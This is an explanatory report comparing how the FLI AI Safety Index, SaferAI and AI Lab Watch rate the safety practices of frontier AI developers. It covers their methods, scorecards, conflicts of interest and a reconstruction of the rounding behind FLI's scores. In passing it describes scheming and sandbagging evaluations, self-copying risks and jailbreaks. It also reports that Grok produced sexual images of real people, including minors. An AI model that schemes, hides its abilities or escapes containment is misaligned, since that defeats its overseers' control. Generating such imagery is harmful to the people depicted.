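# Safety ratings of frontier AI developers and the gaps between them

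## The companies, the raters and the claim they are used to support

Safety ratings of AI developers are scores or grades that outside organizations publish on how companies manage the dangers of the systems they build. Three of them cover frontier developers, the companies that make the most capable general-purpose models: the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the ratings from the research group SaferAI, and those on the website AI Lab Watch. People who cite these ratings usually do so to argue that some developers are more careful than others.

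Press coverage tends to drop the claim's qualifications. In the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *AI Safety Index* (2026), reviewers gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, and xAI an F. An AFP story, Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), put Anthropic at the top of a safety ranking. Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026) opened with "The safest AI company in the world", though his point was that the company faced questions about a reported link between its technology and a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran. FLI describes the index more modestly, as an assessment of how responsibly companies develop and deploy advanced systems. A company can rank first in it even if the reviewers think its precautions are poor.

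Readers turn to ratings because much of what would make a developer careful happens out of sight, including how well it guards its models against theft, how hard its staff try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour before release, and who can overrule them when they object. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess spending on the protection of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training; whoever copies them has the model) because companies rarely disclose it. Most public data on model safety come from developers' own tests, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, and the developers then decide for themselves whether the results permit a release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* describes the public as "at the mercy of a private company grading its own homework".

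Governments have begun to intervene, but case by case. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that the US government had OpenAI limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed the model, and that it had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models over their cyber capabilities. Outsiders learn little about a company's general habits from these interventions, which concern single models and national security. Meanwhile, companies seem to have become less open voluntarily. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) describes a sharp one-year fall in a Stanford-led index of what AI companies publish about their models, though part of the fall may come from changes the researchers made to their indicators between editions.

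In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the paper behind SaferAI's current ratings, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) list the audiences for ratings as regulators who want to know whether a company meets its legal duties, investors, businesses that build on other firms' models and inherit their risks, and campaigners. They also expect ratings to change companies' behaviour. A company that worries about recruiting staff or its standing with regulators has a reason to respond to a low rating, and when one developer adopts a safeguard, its rivals find it harder to call it impractical.

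### The companies

The comparison centres on seven companies. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and Zvi mentions in *AI #195* that it was due to float on the stock market in November 2026. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and develops Gemini. Meta, which owns Facebook, became prominent in AI with its openly released Llama models, and its newer line is called Muse. xAI is Elon Musk's AI company and makes Grok. Hiscott and colleagues call it SpaceXAI.

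The other two companies, Zhipu and DeepSeek, are Chinese, and both release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Zhipu now goes by Z.ai. SaferAI's researchers use the old name and FLI uses the new one, so a reader comparing the two sources could easily mistake Zhipu for two firms.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) later added two more companies. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, covered eight companies, including Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models. Mistral, from France, became the ninth in the summer of 2026. FLI selects companies mostly by the strength of their models, for which it consulted the public Arena leaderboard on 11 April 2026, and by whether they keep investing in new ones. It also wants at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, which probably helps to explain why it added Mistral. DeepSeek had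 no model near the top of the field on the day of selection, but FLI kept it for one more edition because of its sustained research effort.

### What outsiders can read

A safety framework is a company's own published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first framework appeared in September of that year. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025.

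Most frameworks have an if-then structure. The company describes a way a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which this becomes a serious worry. One threshold in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If tests show that a model has reached the threshold, the company must add protections, typically tighter security around the weights and limits on what users can get the model to do. The company also promises to stop deploying or developing the model if it cannot make the protections good enough, which is called a pause commitment. METR found conditions for halting deployment in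 nine of the twelve policies and for halting development in eight, but several companies have since weakened their commitments.

Publishing a framework is no longer purely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows exactly what a violation would be. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework. Zhipu and Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but did not publish a framework afterwards, and DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging all four to publish one.

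Whether a framework's "if" condition is met depends on dangerous-capability evaluations. These test whether a model can do things that would cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems, copying itself to other machines without permission or running an influence campaign. In some, testers give the model a set of questions and compare its answers with those of experts. Others are uplift trials, controlled experiments that measure how much more people can achieve with the model's help than without it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices, checked whether the model could automate parts of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark. A half-hearted test can make a capable model look harmless, so testers try to draw out everything a model can do, a step called elicitation. A low result means little unless the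 reader knows how hard the testers tried.

Developers usually report such results in a system card or model card, a technical document that accompanies a new model and covers its capabilities, limitations and safety tests. Raters use the two terms more or less interchangeably. In a framework, a company makes commitments about models it has yet to build, whereas in a card it reports what it did with one model at one time. A rater who gives credit for past practice may be rewarding something the company no longer does. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model without a fixed list of dangers to look for. For this reason, Stelling and colleagues doubt whether such a paper earns credit today if the current framework doesn't mention the practice.

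Frameworks, model cards and answers to a rater's questions are all disclosure, meaning what a company publishes or tells a rater about its practices. Disclosure can differ from conduct, which is what the company does. A developer with strict internal rules may publish almost nothing, and another may make commitments it does not keep. As an example of broken commitments, Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after committing in its framework to share evaluation results. There is little to cite for strict but undisclosed practices because they are not public. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice and that it must assume official company reports are truthful.

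### The raters and their interests

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Its president is Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT. According to the web page for FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the first edition came out in November 2024 and covered six companies, and further editions followed in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. A panel of outside experts grades the companies using evidence that FLI's staff collect. The series is still running, and in early December 2026 FLI's home page listed the Summer 2026 edition among its recent projects, with no newer one.

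FLI is also openly a campaigning organisation. In its press release for the December 2025 edition, *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, Tegmark complained that American AI companies "remain less regulated than restaurants" and lobby against binding standards. Because FLI wants binding rules, it has an interest in showing that voluntary effort falls short. That gives it a motive to mark down the whole industry, though less obviously to favour one company over another. But some of FLI's own causes are part of the comparison. The Index's indicators include whether a company has endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable, and whether the company filled in FLI's survey. FLI says, however, that it chose its panellists for their expertise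 and absence of conflicts of interest, and it leaves the grading to them.

SaferAI is a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. Its first ratings date from 2024 and drew on everything the companies had made public. It now rates only safety frameworks, partly because big companies publish so much more than small ones that a wider search might favour the big ones. The twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Zhipu and DeepSeek have no score because there was no framework to read. The Future of Life Institute dates SaferAI's latest update to July 2026.

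SaferAI has a more ordinary professional conflict of interest. It helped write the safety framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and then scored that framework alongside eleven others. It discloses this in footnotes. The 65 criteria also derive from an earlier proposal whose first author, Siméon Campos, co-wrote the ratings. A company that takes SaferAI's advice on its framework will presumably score well on SaferAI's criteria. Any examiner who also teaches has the same problem, and Stelling and colleagues publish the quotations and reasoning behind each score so that others can check them. G42 is not one of the seven companies, so the effect on the main comparison is at most indirect.

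AI Lab Watch is the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) launched the site on 30 April 2024, before either of the other two ratings had a long record, and described it as "unincorporated, unfunded, not affiliated with any orgs/people". Stein-Perlman rebuilt the scorecard from scratch in May 2025. AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard* also announced a sister site on companies' dangerous-capability evaluations, which he believed to be almost the only outside analysis of them. Both sites appear to be dormant, and the Future of Life Institute dates their last updates to September 2025. AI Lab Watch's coverage is also narrower than the Institute's, which had to add research from companies that AI Lab Watch does not track.

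Stein-Perlman has no organisation to promote and does not work for Anthropic, and his scorecard reflects his own judgement. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. When a commenter asked why it then had so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute.

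Stein-Perlman and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) disagree on at least one substantive point about what care requires. In an undated comment, Stein-Perlman wrote that a responsible developer should not pause unilaterally, though it should speak frankly about its situation and what it would do in different circumstances. FLI urges Anthropic to restore the pause commitment that the company weakened in 2026. The same decision could therefore count against a company with one rater and not with the other.

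The three raters are also not wholly separate. FLI grades safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and drawing on evidence that SaferAI supplied, and its grades for technical safety research build on AI Lab Watch's tracking. FLI's reviewers do their own scoring, but when two ratings draw on the same evidence, their agreement supports the claim less strongly than it would if each rater had gathered its own evidence.

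## The AI Safety Index and its expert panel

The AI Safety Index is a structured way of collecting expert opinion. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gathers the evidence, and its reviewers award letter grades without using a formula, so a company's score depends on what FLI shows them and on what they think matters.

### From evidence to a grade

The Summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators, 35 of them from the previous edition. FLI added one on serious incidents involving a company's products and one on military use. Risk assessment has six indicators, which cover testing of a company's current flagship model, including tests by outsiders before release. Current harms has nine, including user privacy, watermarking (marks that identify AI-made content) and scores on public safety benchmarks. The four indicators under safety frameworks cover a company's published safety policies, and the four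 under existential safety cover plans and research for keeping control of systems that match or exceed human abilities. Governance and accountability also has four, which cover a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers. Information sharing is the largest and most varied domain, with ten indicators, including publication of system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything), signatures on voluntary codes, and positions on AI regulation.

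FLI says it designed the indicators around what companies disclose and concentrated on areas where it could identify meaningful differences between them. This is a sensible way to build a comparison, but it probably makes the differences look wider than a random sample of safety practices would. FLI adds that its focus on documents may undervalue things that are hard to document, such as safety culture.

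FLI's staff gather evidence from system cards, research papers, company policies, interviews with executives, testimony to governments, benchmark results and press reports. Some of the material comes from other groups, including SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders who want to raise concerns and that made FLI's research on whistleblowing policies possible. The staff stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026.

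FLI also emailed the companies a survey on 20 April. Its methodology describes 35 questions, but the questionnaire contains 34: sixteen on whistleblowing, six on external testing, three on the use of new models inside the company and nine on safety practices and teams. Most are multiple choice, and companies may skip any of them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered in recent editions.

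On 3 June FLI sent all this to the reviewers as grading sheets, large tables comparing the nine companies on every indicator. For each indicator, the sheets give a definition, FLI's reasons for thinking it matters, and any relevant provisions of the EU code and of state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Separate notes cover Chinese law. Chinese companies make fewer voluntary safety commitments than American ones, and FLI suggests that this may partly reflect a system in which firms follow government standards and prepare for draft rules. It leaves the reviewers to decide how much credit that deserves.

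The panel has seven members, all volunteers according to the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary. David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and Stuart Russell are machine-learning academics. Russell, who teaches at Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Yi Zeng is a professor at Renmin University of China and founding dean of a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance. Robert Trager, the only new member, directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation.

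The panellists may be independent of the companies, but some have strong public views about the industry. On the web page for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) index, Krueger calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Such harsh views, like FLI's own campaigning, probably affect how high or low the grades are more than how the companies rank. FLI concedes that panellists' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements.

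Reviewers grade only the domains that match their expertise. In each domain, they give every company a letter grade, and they can add a plus or minus and a short justification. FLI describes what each letter means. In risk assessment, for example, a B means robust tests with limited external review, a C means partial tests with little external input, and an F means no credible assessment. The standards are absolute, so in principle every company could get an A, or every company could fail.

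FLI does not prescribe weights for the indicators within a domain, so a reviewer may treat one as decisive and ignore another. In the existential safety domain, for example, FLI counted 40 publications on technical safety research from Google DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI, yet OpenAI received the higher grade. The reviewers evidently gave weight to something other than the number of papers. FLI acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their discretion and keeping the grades consistent.

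FLI converts letter grades into grade-point scores (4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-, 3.3 for a B+ and so on down to 0 for an F) and averages the reviewers' grades in each domain. It then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. Because every domain counts equally, an indicator tends to matter more in a domain with fewer of them. For a reviewer who weighted indicators evenly, each one in safety frameworks would make up 1/24 of the overall score, compared with 1/60 for each one in information sharing.

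FLI keeps individual grades confidential and quotes reviewers' comments without names. This may help reviewers be blunt about companies they deal with professionally. But outsiders cannot tell whether a C+ reflects agreement or the average of an A and a D, so they cannot put a margin of error on any score. Comparisons between domains are especially uncertain because different people graded different domains. Existential safety has the lowest grades, which could be partly because its graders were stricter. Comparisons between companies within one domain are more reliable, as long as the same people graded all nine companies.

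### The Summer 2026 scorecard

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing | Overall grade | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C | 2.01 |
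| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F | 0.33 |

FLI's prose does not always match this table, and the table is more reliable where they differ. The results text gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but the table gives it a C and marks this as a drop from the previous edition. The key findings list C- as the highest grade for existential safety, but the highest in the table is a D+, shared by Anthropic and OpenAI. In one place FLI says there are eight companies but lists nine. None of these discrepancies affects the ranking.

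Another mistake is more substantial because it concerns the evidence. FLI writes that only OpenAI disclosed whether outside testing came before or after staff began using a model widely, but FLI's own grading sheet records Meta's answer that its outside testing finished before wide internal use.

### What the reviewers praised and criticised

Much of the praise for Anthropic concerned documents it has published. The reviewers judged its safety framework the most detailed, with defined thresholds, a named officer responsible for the policy and an outside review of whether the company follows its own procedures. Anthropic is also the only company that publishes both its system prompts and a behaviour specification, which describes how the model should act. One reviewer praised its tests of whether a model can do AI research on its own and whether it schemes, meaning it hides its aims from the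 people in charge of it. But reviewers also noted the lack of an independent audit, objected to the company's military work and criticised its weakened pause commitment. One described its plan for existential risk as "sensible but entirely inadequate".

OpenAI leads in risk assessment, though the scorecard gives the same C+ to all of the top three. Two reviewers thought it covered the broadest range of risks, and its outside testers included government institutes in the US and Britain. They were less satisfied with its decision-making. OpenAI's leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that recommends safeguards, and the company told FLI that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use by its own staff. On current harms, reviewers cited a lawsuit by the family of Adam Raine, which alleges that the company removed safeguards over time. They also criticised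 its shifting political positions, as OpenAI opposed California's Senate Bill 53 and backtracked on Illinois legislation within a month.

The reviewers' main complaint about Google DeepMind was that they could not tell which internal body could stop a release without senior executives' agreement. The framework also describes no audit. They credited the company with basing its security levels on work by RAND, an American research organisation, and FLI praised its watermarking. The reviewers also saw a gap between chief executive Demis Hassabis's public statements about risk and the political behaviour of Google, which they called "largely uncooperative on policy". Retaliation complaints and staff dissent over military contracts hurt the company's record with whistleblowers.

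Meta did best in safety frameworks, where it earned a C-. Reviewers liked its threat modelling, which sets out how somebody could use a model to cause harm, but found its treatment of chemical and biological weapons inadequate. Meta also ran more evaluations than before, though none on manipulation. Its D- in current harms partly reflects its wider record. One reviewer called the company notorious for problems with children's safety and pointed to a jury finding of $375 million. The whistleblowing policy looked reasonable, but reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that stops somebody from criticising the company.

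xAI failed in current harms because of what its product had reportedly done. Reviewers cited reports that Grok generated child sexual abuse material on a large scale and produced nude images of real people, including minors. In risk assessment one reviewer found "gaping holes", such as the absence of any data on whether the model could automate AI research. xAI does have a safety framework, and it received a D for it, but the framework names nobody with the authority to make decisions and no body to audit or oversee them. The reviewers therefore regarded its thresholds as effectively non-binding. FLI also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

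Z.ai was judged the most open of the three Chinese companies.

FLI's highlights mention some safety research that Z.ai has built into its products, but the company has no published framework. FLI attributes its rating largely to the Chinese regulatory environment. Z.ai received an F in risk assessment because its column in the grading sheet is almost empty. The technical report for its GLM-5 model gives a score on a public cybersecurity benchmark, which FLI does not accept as a risk assessment, and the company told FLI that it had commissioned no outside tests before release. Z.ai defers to government guidance on existential risk, an approach FLI calls "complete passivity".

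The reviewers had little to grade for DeepSeek. FLI found no dangerous-capability evaluations for its V4 model, no bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) and no public strategy for existential risk. DeepSeek has signed a Chinese industry pledge on AI safety, but one reviewer dismissed such pledges as generic. Some reviewers saw nothing to evaluate on governance. Others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower, but DeepSeek still received an F.

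The reviewers found that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models in this edition, and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Such criticisms help explain why even the top-rated company has only a C+.

The panel's grades for current harms also departed far from test results. One indicator in this domain, Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, combines five tests, including one of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), into a score between 0 and 1. Alibaba had the highest score, 0.98, but received a C-. Google DeepMind and xAI both scored 0.87, but Google DeepMind got a C and xAI got an F. Given what xAI's Grok had reportedly produced, the reviewers had good reason to look beyond the benchmark. FLI calls benchmark performance a floor and says that the domain probably understates real harm, including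 harm to users' mental health.

Google DeepMind's benchmark figure is also doubtful. FLI's table gives its Gemini model 0.00 on the test for social discrimination, but the reported average of 0.87 matches the mean of the other four tests. With the zero included, the average would be 0.70. The test most likely failed to run, since a capable model is unlikely to get every question wrong. The evidence for xAI also covers two different models, with the risk assessment sheet on Grok 4.1 and the HELM result from Grok 4.3.

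### Rebuilding the scores from the letters

The scorecard gives overall scores to two decimals but domain grades only as letters, and averaging the letter grades does not reproduce the overall scores. Anthropic's six grades convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, while FLI's figure is 2.66. For all nine companies, the same calculation gives a result lower than the published score.

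| Company | Score from letters | Published score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.66 | 0.11 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | 0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 2.01 | 0.06 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.32 | 0.27 |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

FLI seems to round each domain score down to a letter grade, since rounding to the nearest letter should have made some of the rebuilt figures too high, and none is. All nine overall grades fit this rule. Anthropic's 2.66, for example, received a C+ (2.3) even though it is much closer to a B- (2.7).

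Rounding down hides the most information at the bottom of the scale, because an F covers every score from 0 to just under 0.7. A company can therefore get an F in a domain even if a few reviewers gave it a D. Z.ai, which has three Fs, loses the most from rounding. Alibaba ranks ahead of it based on the letter grades, but Z.ai is ahead by 0.01 in the published scores.

The rule also affects the headline grades. If FLI rounded to the nearest letter, Anthropic would get a B-, OpenAI a C+, and xAI and DeepSeek a D- each, leaving Mistral as the only company to fail. Rounding to the nearest letter may explain why FLI's text gives OpenAI a C+, but that grade could equally be left over from the previous edition.

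OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, a gap that one or two different grades could have closed. If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them had raised OpenAI by a single step, such as from a C to a C+, the domain score would have risen by 0.06 and the overall score by 0.01. Two such changes would have been enough. The overall letter grades are therefore a poor guide to small differences. The decimal scores are better, but they also depend on a handful of reviewers.

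### Credit for agreeing with the rater

Two of the ten indicators in information sharing concern FLI's own projects. One records whether a company answered FLI's survey, and the other whether it endorsed the Superintelligence Statement, the open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The second indicator's definition mentions the policy makers, faith leaders and researchers who signed the letter, but not that FLI organised it.

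FLI has reasons for both. It uses the survey to fill gaps in what companies publish, and it publishes the answers in full, so replying is a form of disclosure. It values endorsement of the statement as a public commitment to restraint, especially from a company's leaders. Still, a careful developer could decline to fill in a campaign group's questionnaire or think that a ban is the wrong policy, and neither would be much evidence of how it tests its models.

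Z.ai did best on the statement, which its chief executive signed. FLI found signatures from six current staff at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI, but none from those companies' leaders. It found no signatures from the other five companies. A few employees signing in a private capacity is weak evidence about their employer.

These two indicators probably have little direct effect on the grades. If a reviewer weighted the ten indicators evenly, raising one from an F to an A+ would add about 0.07 to the overall score, so the two together could add at most 0.14. Z.ai answered the survey and had its chief executive's signature, yet it received the same D in information sharing as Alibaba, which had neither. The survey indicator makes no difference among the top four companies, because all of them replied. It could have mattered between Z.ai and Alibaba, whose scores are 0.01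 apart.

The survey has a larger indirect effect, since its answers serve as evidence in other domains. Google DeepMind and Meta do not publish their full whistleblowing policies, and the reviewers learned details of them through the survey. Z.ai reported that it logs internal use of its models and keeps the records for at least 30 days, and FLI credits it in the highlights with some safeguards for internal deployment. The reviewers had no way of knowing whether Alibaba does the same. Openness can also hurt a company. OpenAI said that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, and FLI's recommendations now include a commitment to notify the authorities.

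Credit for agreement matters more when it concerns regulation. One indicator tracks what companies do about AI safety laws, and FLI's grading scale for information sharing also favors support for regulation. An A requires a company to advocate stronger safety and accountability standards, and a C describes a company with mixed or neutral positions on regulation. A developer that disclosed everything but opposed new laws on their merits could not fully meet the description of an A. Anthropic received a B+ in this domain, partly because the reviewers regarded its engagement with policy as generally positive. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which the reviewers found more hostile, each received a B-.

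There is a case for counting lobbying against safety rules, since it is an action that outsiders can check more easily than a company's internal tests. However, people often dispute whether a particular bill would make AI safer, and FLI campaigns for binding rules. Readers who do not share FLI's view of regulation have reason to give the information-sharing grades less weight than the one-sixth they carry in the overall score.

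## SaferAI's scores for published safety frameworks

SaferAI scores only the text of each company's safety framework. It gives no credit for model cards, research papers or survey answers, and it does not consider lobbying, military contracts or product scandals, which affected several grades in the AI Safety Index.

The December 2025 paper by Stelling and colleagues gives the fullest account of SaferAI's ratings, and all the SaferAI scores below come from it. It followed rounds of ratings in October 2024 and July 2025. The scores show where the companies stood in late 2025 and may differ from the current ones, since the Future of Life Institute (FLI) reports that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

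### From a document to a percentage

The 65 criteria fall into four dimensions, and each dimension makes up a quarter of the overall score.

Risk identification covers how a company finds the dangers it needs to manage. SaferAI expects companies to explain which known risks they cover and why they leave others out, and to have a way to discover risks that nobody has listed yet. It also expects risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a model's abilities could lead to harm.

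Risk analysis and evaluation starts from a risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept, ideally expressed as a probability and a severity of harm. To check that it is staying within that limit, the company needs what SaferAI calls key risk indicators, which measure how dangerous a model has become, and key control indicators, which measure how well the protections work. Each risk threshold should have a matching control threshold. For example, a company might promise that once a model can help with a certain kind of attack, fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts will succeed. If it cannot achieve that, its pause commitment should apply.

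Risk treatment covers containment measures, which keep a model from being stolen or copying itself out of the company's systems, and deployment measures, which keep users from misusing it. SaferAI also looks for assurance processes, which provide positive evidence that a model is safe when the other protections may not be enough, chiefly because the model might act against its developers. Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and what outsiders can see. It includes audits, board oversight and the company's safety culture.

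Within each dimension, the researchers weight the criteria by how important they think each one is. If all 65 counted equally, each would be worth about 1.5% of the overall score. The researchers use a checklist for each criterion and choose from seven possible scores:

| Score | What the researchers found in the framework |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention of the subject |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement with almost no detail |
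| 25% | Some sign of planning, with sparse detail |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including unusual cases |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

Stelling and colleagues explain that the steps are smaller near the ends of the scale because distinguishing a framework that omits a criterion from one that barely mentions it takes more precision than distinguishing two middling ones. In the middle of the scale, a grader who changes their mind once can move a criterion's score by 25 points, which would shift the overall score by about 0.4 points if the criterion has average weight. The researchers give credit for describing a process, whether or not it would work well.

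SaferAI gives a company a lower score for writing "we may consider" a safeguard than for writing "we will" adopt it. Its researchers want companies to settle their precautions before a danger appears, so that staff, regulators and the public can examine the plans and later check whether the company followed them, and optional wording gives them little to check. The deduction need not be severe. Google DeepMind lists protections that it "may include" once a model reaches a misuse threshold, and it still received 50% for defining its deployment measures. No company scored higher on that criterion. On some criteria, a company can also make up for soft wording by having third parties audit what it does, or earn full marks another way, such as hiring outsiders to run evaluations that it does not run rigorously itself.

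One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored risk governance. Two others then reviewed every score for sound reasoning and consistency between companies, and the team revisited the scores until few disagreements remained. When a company revised its framework during the assessment, the team rescored the affected criteria. Scoring 12 companies on 65 criteria produced 780 scores, each with quotations, an explanation and a suggestion for improvement. The explanations and suggestions total more than 100,000 words.

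The reviewers started from existing scores, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had scored the frameworks independently. But outsiders can check any of the 780 scores against the framework's text, which they can't do with FLI's confidential grades.

### Risk tolerance at Meta and Google DeepMind

One of the 65 criteria is whether a company defines its risk tolerance at least qualitatively for every risk it covers. The company can give a number, such as deaths for biological risks or economic damage for cyberattacks, or describe a scenario in words.

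Meta scored 75%, the highest of the twelve companies. For each area of risk, its framework lists the "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent". One outcome for cyber risk is widespread economic damage to individuals or companies from large-scale scams. This is concrete enough for a reader to consider whether a given model would make it more likely.

Google DeepMind scored 10%. It says its capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels, correspond to a "heightened risk of severe harm", but it does not define those terms. It also declines to set a tolerance for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, because it considers its thresholds for that risk exploratory. The company evidently recognizes that some level of risk is unacceptable, but its framework does not specify that level.

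Even Meta's answer is only part of a risk tolerance, since it names the outcomes to avoid but not the probability the company would accept. A separate SaferAI criterion requires companies to combine severity with probability, and none does well on it. Meta got 10% for saying it hoped its framework would encourage research on quantifying risks. OpenAI also got 10%. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions, but doesn't say what probability of that harm it would tolerate. Almost every company scored 0% on consulting outsiders about its tolerance and on justifying departures from industry norms.

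After weighting, Meta's 75% becomes 22% for the whole group of criteria on setting a risk tolerance. That is still the best result, and Google DeepMind is below 10%. Google DeepMind scored better elsewhere in the same dimension. It got 50% for measurable security targets because it ties its RAND-based security levels to its capability thresholds, while all but two companies got nothing. Meta promises safeguards that reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining moderate, and got 10% for that. In risk analysis and evaluation as a whole, Meta scored 27% and Google DeepMind 21%. Because the dimension is a quarter of the total, a 65-point difference on one criterion becomes a 1.5-point difference in the overall score.

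### The December 2025 scores

The paper covers five of the seven companies in the main comparison, along with G42, Microsoft, Amazon, the chipmaker NVIDIA, the coding start-up Magic, Naver of South Korea and Cohere of Canada.

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
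| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
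| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Anthropic ranked first because of its governance score. OpenAI scored higher in risk identification and in risk analysis and evaluation, and came close in risk treatment, but Anthropic was 14 points ahead in governance. One governance criterion is having an executive in charge of risk, on which Anthropic scored 75%, three companies scored 25%, and the median was 0%. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, Anthropic had promised a Responsible Scaling Officer since the first version of its policy. Governance also accounts for about two-thirds of Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind, whose 12% in governance was one of the lowest scores.

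In risk treatment, Anthropic was the only company to score 100% for how often it evaluates its models, because it set the interval in both time and computing power used for training. OpenAI scored 90% for explaining how it draws out a model's full abilities during a test.

OpenAI's lead in risk identification comes partly from dividing the risks it tracks into fine categories. For example, one category of danger from autonomous models is sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. OpenAI was also unusual in giving a numerical threshold. For AI that improves itself, the threshold is an advance as large as the one from its o1 model to o3, made in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustained for several months. Most companies use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help would count as meaningful.

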